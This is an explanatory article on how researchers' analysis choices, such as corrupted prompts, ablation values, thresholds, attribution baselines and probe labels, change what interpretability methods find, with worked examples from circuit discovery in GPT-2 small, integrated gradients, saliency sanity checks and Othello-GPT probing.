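# How Analysis Choices Change What Interpretability Finds in a Neural Network

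## How researchers decide which parts of a network matter

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets its numerical weights, often billions of them. Nobody specifies the computation those weights carry out, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Some look for the parts of an input that drove a decision, such as the pixels that led an image classifier to answer "dog". Others look for the parts inside the network that produce a behaviour, which they call mechanistic interpretability.

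Findings in mechanistic interpretability often take the form of a short list of the parts of a network that matter for a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that examined roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and kept 68 as the ones that let the model complete a span of years with a later year. Such a list depends partly on the model and partly on the researchers' choices about which prompts to use, what to compare them with, how to score a connection and how low a score is too low to keep. Other reasonable choices can produce a different list.

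### A transformer as a graph

Most of the language models that researchers study this way are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers updates these vectors, and the model then uses the last token's vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately using simple units called neurons. Heads, MLPs and neurons are all components, parts that a researcher can study separately. A component's activations are the values it produces on a particular input.

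The usual way of picturing how components interact comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. A component reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. The stream itself does no processing, so at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that components have added so far. After two layers, that is:

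stream = starting vector + heads of layer 1 + MLP of layer 1 + heads of layer 2 + MLP of layer 2

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treats this step as roughly a reweighting of the terms in the sum.

Each component's output is added to the residual stream and stays there, so a head in layer 2 can directly influence an MLP in layer 11. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that because components interact only through the stream, their reads and writes define a graph. The components are the nodes, and an edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. A head reads the stream separately for its query, key and value. The query and key determine which positions it attends to, and the value determines what it takes from them. Analysts therefore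 often give a head three incoming edges for every earlier component.

That convention fixes the size of the graph. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. A head with *n* complete layers before it has 1 + 13*n* possible sources (the starting vector and 13 components per earlier layer), and each source connects to it by three edges. An MLP has one edge from each of the same sources and one from each of the 12 heads in its own layer. The final output has one edge from each of the 157 sources in the model. The total is 32,491 edges, the figure *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives for this model.

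A circuit is a subset of a network's components or edges that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. A graph with 32,491 edges has 2^32,491 subsets of edges, too many to test, so researchers commonly score each component or edge and keep those that score well.

### From a behaviour to a circuit

The analyst first chooses a behaviour narrow enough to measure and prompts that elicit it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The analyst also needs a measure of how well the model does. A popular one is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". Others are the probability of the right answer, accuracy, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two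 sets of next-token probabilities differ. These measures can rank the same component differently. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most, but warn that it also improves when an intervention damages the model in a way that lowers the wrong answer's score.

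To measure what a component contributes, the analyst must next choose what to replace its activation with. Ablation means overwriting an activation to remove what it carries. The replacement can be zero, the component's mean over many prompts, its value from a run with random noise in the input, or its value on another prompt. In the last case, researchers compare a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, which is altered to remove the information the behaviour needs. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and sentence form, so the comparison picks out components that deal with landmarks. An Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead pick out components that track the language. Methods that attribute an image classifier's answer to pixels require a similar choice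 of baseline, the reference image that represents "no information".

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that replacing an activation with its mean, or with its value on a similar prompt, removes only the information that varies across the prompts and keeps what they share, such as general grammar. Replacing it with zero removes both kinds of information and can push the model into a state it never reaches in ordinary use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared random noise with swapped words on one task and found that the two corruptions singled out inconsistent sets of attention heads.

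The analyst also chooses the unit of analysis, which can be whole layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, the edges between them, or features, which are directions that a second model called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran the same six tasks on five models, once with heads and MLPs as the units and once with neurons. The models had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. For each prompt they selected the top-scoring tenth of the units, and they defined a task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of its prompts. With heads and MLPs, under one scoring method, a median of 88.6% of the units selected for a single prompt belonged to the task's circuit. Yet ablating that circuit reduced accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than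 ablating another task's circuit. With neurons, the median overlap fell to 3.9%, but ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another's. An analyst who looked only at heads and MLPs would therefore be inclined to conclude that these models lack dedicated machinery for each task, while one who looked only at neurons would be inclined to conclude that they have it.

Then the scoring. An attribution score is a number stating how much an input or component contributed to an output, and the standard way of obtaining one for a component is activation patching. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model, here with invented numbers:

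1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Colosseum is in". The analyst stores every activation and notes a logit difference of 4 in favour of Rome.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Louvre is in". The analyst stores the activations again, and the difference is now −4.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the clean prompt once more, but the analyst overwrites one component's activation with its stored value from the corrupted run. Everything downstream recomputes. If the difference drops from 4 to 1, the component scores 3.

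To score an edge, the analyst changes only what one chosen later component receives and lets all the others see the original value.

Patching also works in the opposite direction, by placing a clean activation into a corrupted run, and the two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not repair it, so the restoring experiment misses them. If either one is enough, corrupting only A has no effect because B still works, and the same is true in reverse. The corrupting experiment then misses both, while restoring either one repairs the behaviour. Trained models contain backups of this kind, so the difference matters in practice.

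Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used restoration to study a sound classifier. They gave it a recording of rain and inserted activations stored from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Replacing the first layer's MLP output changed the classifier's answer to "vacuum cleaner", raising that label's logit from 0.002 to 7.753. Replacing the second or third layer's MLP output instead also changed the answer, so any one of the three was sufficient to restore it. Testing whether the classifier needs any one of them requires patching in the other direction.

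Patching every edge of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million patched runs, so many researchers estimate each edge's importance from gradients instead. Others train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. A probe can show that information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

A patching score describes one pair of prompts, but most claims are about a whole task, so researchers summarize scores across many pairs, usually with the mean. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact scores for the edges of GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. A median gives less weight to a few extreme prompts. Li and Subramani's rule counts how often a unit is selected and ignores the size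 of its effect once it is selected.

Researchers then use a threshold to choose which edges to keep, either a minimum score or a fixed number such as the top 100. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, tests edges one at a time, working backward from the output. It permanently removes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than the threshold. Each removal changes the graph used to test the next edge, so the order can affect the result, as it did in one of their tasks.

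Last, the analyst tests the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit alone has 3, the circuit recovers 75%. The whole network always recovers 100%, so the figure means little without the circuit's size. It can also exceed 100%, because some heads make the right answer less likely and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. The analyst also has to make several of the earlier decisions again for this test. Miller and colleagues list six decisions, including what value replaces the ablated parts, whether to ablate components or edges, and whether to ablate at all token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination.

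A circuit is the output of a selection rule applied to averaged scores. It depends on the model and on everything that went into the scores, the average and the rule. Méloux and colleagues state that a circuit is "not solely a product of the model", and Makou and colleagues include this dependence in their definition of a circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* defines notation for a specification, meaning one complete set of analysis choices. A specification has eight entries: the discovery objective, the ablation, the corruption, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, the random seed and the unit.

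### Five edges and two thresholds

This example uses invented scores to show how the last steps can affect the result. An analyst scores five edges, averages each edge's scores over 50 prompts, then repeats the process with 50 new prompts of the same kind.

| Edge | Average score, first 50 prompts | Average score, second 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.29 |
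| D | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.06 |

In the first column, a threshold of 0.5 keeps edges A and B, and a threshold of 0.25 keeps A, B, C and D. Researchers usually compare such circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no edges in common score 0. These two circuits share two of four edges, so their index is 0.5.

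At a threshold of 0.3, the first column gives a circuit with edges A, B and C, and the second gives one with A, B and D. No score differs by more than 0.03 between the columns, but these small differences move C and D across the threshold. The circuits again share two edges out of four, so the index is 0.5. The index therefore doesn't distinguish between the earlier comparison, where the larger circuit contains the smaller one, and this one, where each circuit has an edge the other lacks. It also gives no extra weight to A and B, the strongest edges, which all of these circuits contain.

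### Three reasons why results differ

The switch between C and D is sampling noise. The analyst wants each edge's average score over all prompts of a certain kind but has only 50 of them. More prompts reduce the noise. If an edge's scores have a standard deviation of half their mean, as in the measurements on GPT-2 small, an average over 25 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, and an average over 2,500 has a standard error of 1%. Edges very close to the threshold need the most prompts. Methods that learn by trial which edges to drop add their own randomness, which the analyst can measure by repeating the run with different seeds. More data does not remove real differences between prompts. If a model handles two sentence patterns by different routes, the average will combine both routes however many prompts it includes.

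The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.25 also give different circuits because the result depends on the analyst's choices. Unlimited prompts would not remove this difference, or those caused by changing the ablation, metric or scoring method, and the differences can be large. When Li and Subramani scored heads and MLPs by two methods, the circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. Circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so in these experiments changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

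More data makes each of these answers more precise but doesn't make them agree. Researchers can instead argue for one choice over the others, or rerun the analysis under several choices to see which edges remain. Some differences are legitimate. The Louvre prompt and the Italian prompt test different things, so researchers shouldn't expect both to identify the same components. Differences are a problem when they come from choices that analysts regard as interchangeable.

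Non-identifiability is a deeper problem, in which several different explanations fit all the possible evidence equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated it on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. When they interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, they found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, more than 45,000 in total. XOR has only four input combinations, and all 85 circuits get all four right, so no further input could distinguish them. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000.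 Preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one.

These are toy networks, and the result may not fully carry over to large ones. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, which suggests that the same may be true of other models that perform many tasks. But the same researchers also extracted the last layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers alone. Some would also argue that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and allows people to change it. That position is fair for someone who wants to control a model, but harder to hold for someone who says that a particular circuit is *the* way the model performs a task.

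More data of the same kind cannot resolve non-identifiability, where several explanations meet the same criterion. Ruling any of them out requires a stricter criterion that some of them fail.

In practice the three causes occur together, so an analyst who finds two different circuits has to separate them by experiment. The analyst can reveal sampling noise by redrawing the prompts with every analysis choice fixed, and sensitivity by changing one choice with the prompts fixed. Non-identifiability is the hardest to establish in a large model, because nobody can enumerate the alternatives. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard caution that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since some of the instability may come from noise or from approximate scores that better methods could improve.

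## Pixel attributions and the choice of baseline

Researchers faced these problems earlier with image classifiers, where they scored the pixels of the input. A saliency map shows these scores as an image of the same shape as the input, with bright spots marking the pixels that a method rates as important to the classifier's answer.

One of the earliest kinds of saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score for the chosen class changes when a pixel changes slightly. This method fails when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives x no importance, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

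### Integrated gradients

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline and averages the gradient along the straight path from there to the real input:

attribution of pixel i = (input i − baseline i) × average gradient for pixel i along the path

With x for the input, x′ for the baseline and f for the network's output, that is:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, the analyst averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path. For the tiny network, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference between input and baseline, which is 2, gives x an attribution of 1.

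That figure equals the full change in output because integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means the attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′). Circuit researchers later used the method to score edges instead of pixels.

Many other paths lead from a baseline to an input, and each gives a different complete attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but that other sets of axioms do single out the method. These arguments all take the baseline as given. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline that represents absence and has a score near zero, such as a black image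 in object recognition.

### One input, three baselines

Several baselines can satisfy that advice. For example, a network with two input features that computes f = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 1 at (1, 1), the input to be explained. It outputs 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so all three have the neutral score that a baseline should have.

From (0, 0), both features rise together. The output stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then climbs, so the average gradient is 0.5 for each feature. Each feature rises by 1, so its attribution is 0.5.

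When the baseline is (1, 0), only x2 changes. Since x1 equals its baseline value, the first factor in the formula is zero and x1 gets no credit. The output rises steadily with x2, whose average gradient is 1, so x2 gets all the credit. When the baseline is (0, 1), x1 gets all the credit instead.

| Baseline | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
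| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

There is no sampling noise here, and the network's formula is known. The three rows can be read as answers to three different questions. With a baseline of (0, 0), the analyst asks how the features share the credit when both start switched off, while with (1, 0) the analyst asks what x2 added once x1 was already on. On this reading, both answers are right and don't conflict.

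Some recent work treats the baseline as part of the question being asked. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes the question clear. To explain why a classifier found a tumour in a tissue slide, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline, so that the map shows what distinguishes the tumour from other tissue.

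The reply is convincing when the analyst has a contrast like this in mind. It helps less when the analyst only wants an image that contains "no information", because several images could serve, each leads to a different question, and there is no reason to prefer one question over the others.

### Black, blurred or random

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* how easily an analyst can change the question by accident. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network for the shifted images by adjusting the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights, and their outputs and gradients are identical for corresponding images.

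Plain gradient maps were the same for both networks, but maps that multiply the gradient by the input differed. Integrated gradients gave different maps with an all-zero baseline, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. The maps were identical when the baseline was a uniform image of the darkest pixel value in the data. When the researchers added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a constant, the pattern showed up in the attribution maps for every integrated-gradients baseline they tried, including the dark one.

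They concluded that a reliable method should be unaffected by changes that leave the model's behaviour alone. A defender of integrated gradients could answer that the analyst should have shifted the baseline along with the images. The differences between image and baseline would then stay the same, as would the gradients along the path, so the attributions would match. The experiment is therefore mainly a warning against defining a baseline by a number such as zero without checking what it depicts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that zero is the default in many implementations.

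A black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, because input minus baseline is zero there. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with Inception V4, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, where the black parts of a killer whale got no credit. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. The paper also gives a medical example, in which a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal but would get no importance if the baseline were also zero.

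They compared several alternatives:

- The valid image farthest from the input has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the original and so hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy removes detail in a way people find intuitive, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
- Random noise will match the input at some pixels by chance, so the analyst has to average over many draws.
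- Averaging over images from the training set, a method called expected gradients, avoids artificial images as baselines but needs more samples to settle.

To compare the baselines, the researchers took 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the pixels ranked highest in each map, and measured how far the class score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline may score better when it resembles the method of removal. When they removed a box around each map's centre of mass, all the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than a random map. The researchers don't name a best baseline.

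*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found a similar pattern when it scored three methods under three baselines, using 500 ImageNet images and the ResNet18 network. Guided and spectral integrated gradients are variants that follow different paths from the baseline to the input. Higher scores are better.

| Method | All-zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
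|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline nearly doubled the original method's score. It also changed the ranking of the methods, which differs in every column. A comparison made with one baseline may therefore not hold with another.

*FRInGe* (2026) reviews proposals to make attributions depend less on the choice of baseline by averaging over baselines, building sets of them or weighting the candidates. Averaging reduces the dependence on any single image, but Sturmfels and colleagues note that the analyst must then choose a distribution to draw baselines from. A simpler precaution is to run the analysis with two different baselines. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) does this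 for a model that detects depression from brain recordings. One baseline is a silent signal, and the other is random noise with the same mean and variance as the data.

### Randomising the weights

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a real classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two ways to test saliency methods without one.

In the weight-randomisation test, the analyst replaces the trained weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map each time. If the map barely changes, it can't be revealing much about what the network learned. In the label test, the analyst trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can only memorise the labels, and the researchers trained theirs to over 95% training accuracy. A map that explains how images relate to their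 labels should look different for the two networks.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network and produces sharp, attractive pictures, but these hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

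The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. When they ignored the signs of the attributions, the ranking of pixels stayed similar, and a bird in one photo remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline survived partly because the formula gives zero to any pixel that equals its baseline, whatever the weights are. For a digit on a black background, with a black baseline, only the digit's pixels can get a nonzero attribution.

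In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the test itself, observing that its images mostly showed one centred object. The map for an untrained network may highlight that object too, and then its similarity to the trained network's map is not evidence against the method. They built images from two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photo for the trained network and both photos for an untrained one, so it passed the test on this task.

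Sturmfels and colleagues constructed a case in which a sound method appears to fail. They hid the class of each digit in noise scattered over the whole image. A network with over 99% accuracy then had much the same attribution map as a random network, because the useful information was spread across the image.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. The usual similarity measures are close to their minimum for two unrelated noise patterns, so a method that outputs pure noise scores very well. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output before or after randomisation, and a faithful map has to leave it dark both times. They also covered parts of images with blurred patches and checked how well each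 map predicted the effect on the classifier. Guided backpropagation clearly beat both plain and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than both in the randomisation test.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström et al., 2024) proposed two fixes to these checks. The first averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The second replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the saliency map becomes when all the model's weights are randomized.

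The test remains in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it as a measure of whether an explanation reflects the model, and *LAYER* (2025) applies it to a network that analyses medical images for signs of back pain. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and treats the test as one diagnostic among others. Its own method produced almost identical maps after the researchers randomised the last three layers of a classifier, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. This is a failure by the 2018 standard, but in light of the later criticism it is a reason to examine what the remaining layers do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test.

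### How often methods disagree

An analyst has to choose a method as well as a baseline. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They meant that the methods gave different top features, ranked them in a different order, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. They expected the numbers themselves to differ and didn't count that as disagreement.

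The researchers turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to six methods. Four of the methods use gradients, including integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The other two alter the input and observe how the output changes. LIME fits a simple linear model to the results, and KernelSHAP estimates the average effect of adding each feature to different combinations of the others.

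The apparent disagreement between methods depended on the data and the measure. On criminal-justice records with seven features, the methods agreed fairly well on the top five, but any two sets of five out of seven share at least three members, so the shared fraction could not have fallen below 0.6. On news sentences, the researchers compared the methods' lists of the top 11 words. For most pairs of methods, under 10% of the words appeared in the same position in both lists. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001. The two pairs differ in their methods as well as their units, so the units may not be the only cause of the gap.

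On the criminal-justice records, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient times input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This makes sense because plain gradients and SmoothGrad both describe the slope around the input, while the other two weight the slope by the feature's distance from its baseline value. A feature with a steep slope can still contribute little to the difference from the baseline if its value is close to the baseline value.

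Practitioners had no settled way to resolve disagreements between explanation methods. In a second study, 14 participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as a favourite method, five had no way of resolving them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree on it. This makes the new model's explanations more consistent, but it doesn't settle which explanation of the original model was right.

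### What an attribution can't guarantee

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help. An analyst might take a positive attribution on income to mean that it would. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can be no better than guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the method that KernelSHAP approximates, have both properties. The user sees only the attribution and must decide between two descriptions of how the output depends on one feature near its present value, for instance "rising" and "falling". The theorem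 makes two assumptions:

1. The feature is continuous, with room to vary on both sides of its present value, and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user asks about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that fit either description inside that neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

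Under these assumptions, every decision rule satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of accepting "rising" when it is true, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of rejecting "rising" when "falling" is true. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

Under completeness, a model's behavior far from the input can always mask its behavior nearby. If a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal f(x) − f(x′), where x is the input and x′ is the baseline. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. The model f(x) = x gives an attribution of 1, and its output rises as the feature increases. Another model's output climbs from 0 to 2 by the halfway point, falls back to 1 at the input and keeps falling. Its attribution is also 1, but a small increase in the feature lowers the output.

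This is a worst-case result over all the models in the class. The theorem doesn't rule out that training might produce only models whose attributions are informative. The researchers tested this possibility in networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the feature mattered locally.

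The theorem doesn't rule out every use of attribution methods. If the model is linear, standard attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete, and they reliably detect the effect of small enough changes. In the experiments, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance on tabular data, though not on images. An attribution can also still be read as a comparison with the baseline. In the earlier example, x2 gets a credit of 1 with the baseline (1, 0), which is exactly how much the output would fall if x2 went back to 0.

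A separate limit applies when features are strongly correlated. Equally good models can then rely on those features differently, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable across the models, and complete, meaning it orders every pair of features.

A user with a specific question can also skip attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs of the model this takes for ten pixels that might contain a watermark, assuming a limit on how sharply the model's output can change. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1%, catching over 90% of real effects with no false alarms.

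## Probing an Othello-playing network for the board

Researchers use probes to find out whether a network's activations carry a given piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun. To train a probe, they run the network on many examples with known answers, store the activations at one layer, and fit a small classifier to predict the answers from those activations. The network's weights stay fixed. If the classifier does well on new examples, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the information at that layer.

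A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe, usually a small MLP, can combine activations in more complicated ways. The researcher also chooses the labels, the layer, the training examples and the regularisation, which limits how closely the probe can fit its training data. In a well-known case with the board game Othello, changing the labels overturned a conclusion about how a network stores information.

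### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the moves, as tokens such as "C4", without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that open with C5 still had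 an error rate of 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. For comparison, they trained the same probes on a network with random weights. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, while the nonlinear probe recovered almost the whole board. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board and that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

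They also tested whether the network uses this information. For each of 1,000 positions, they chose one square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onward and let the network predict the next move. They then compared its top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing moves and wrong ones. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

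### Mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found a neuron in the same network that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Black and white take turns, so the neuron was tracking which discs belonged to the player about to move.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, followed this up by relabelling the squares as mine, yours or empty from that player's point of view. Linear probes now worked almost perfectly:

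| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe on an untrained network, the baseline in both studies, reached about 73% accuracy in the first and at most 37% in the second. The second figure is well below the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game. The two groups probably set up the comparison differently, so "better than an untrained network" can mean quite different things in different papers.

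The linear probe also made editing much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, the researchers added the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

where α sets the size of the push. On 1,000 test cases this left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient-descent method and 2.723 without an edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors.

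### Colour as an exclusive-or

The two sets of labels describe the same board, so it may seem odd that one is so much harder to read. Nanda proposed that the network stores whose turn it is separately from whose disc is on each square. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. There are four cases:

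| To move | Disc | t | m | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | black |
| Black | yours | 1 | −1 | white |
| White | mine | −1 | 1 | white |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | black |

A disc is black when t and m are equal and white when they differ. This is the exclusive-or function, and no linear probe can compute it. Suppose a probe answers "black" whenever the score pt + qm + r is positive:

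- To get both black cases right, it needs p + q + r > 0 and −p − q + r > 0. Adding these gives r > 0.
- To get both white cases right, it needs p − q + r < 0 and −p + q + r < 0. Adding these gives r < 0.

These can't both be true, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right. The score t + m − 1 gets three right, since it is positive only in the first row and therefore wrong only in the last. If the four cases are equally likely, a linear probe's accuracy is at most 75%. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the score m gets all four right. A nonlinear probe with two hidden units can also get the colour right in all four cases by computing max(0, t + m) + max(0, −t − m) − 1, which is 1 for black and −1 for white.

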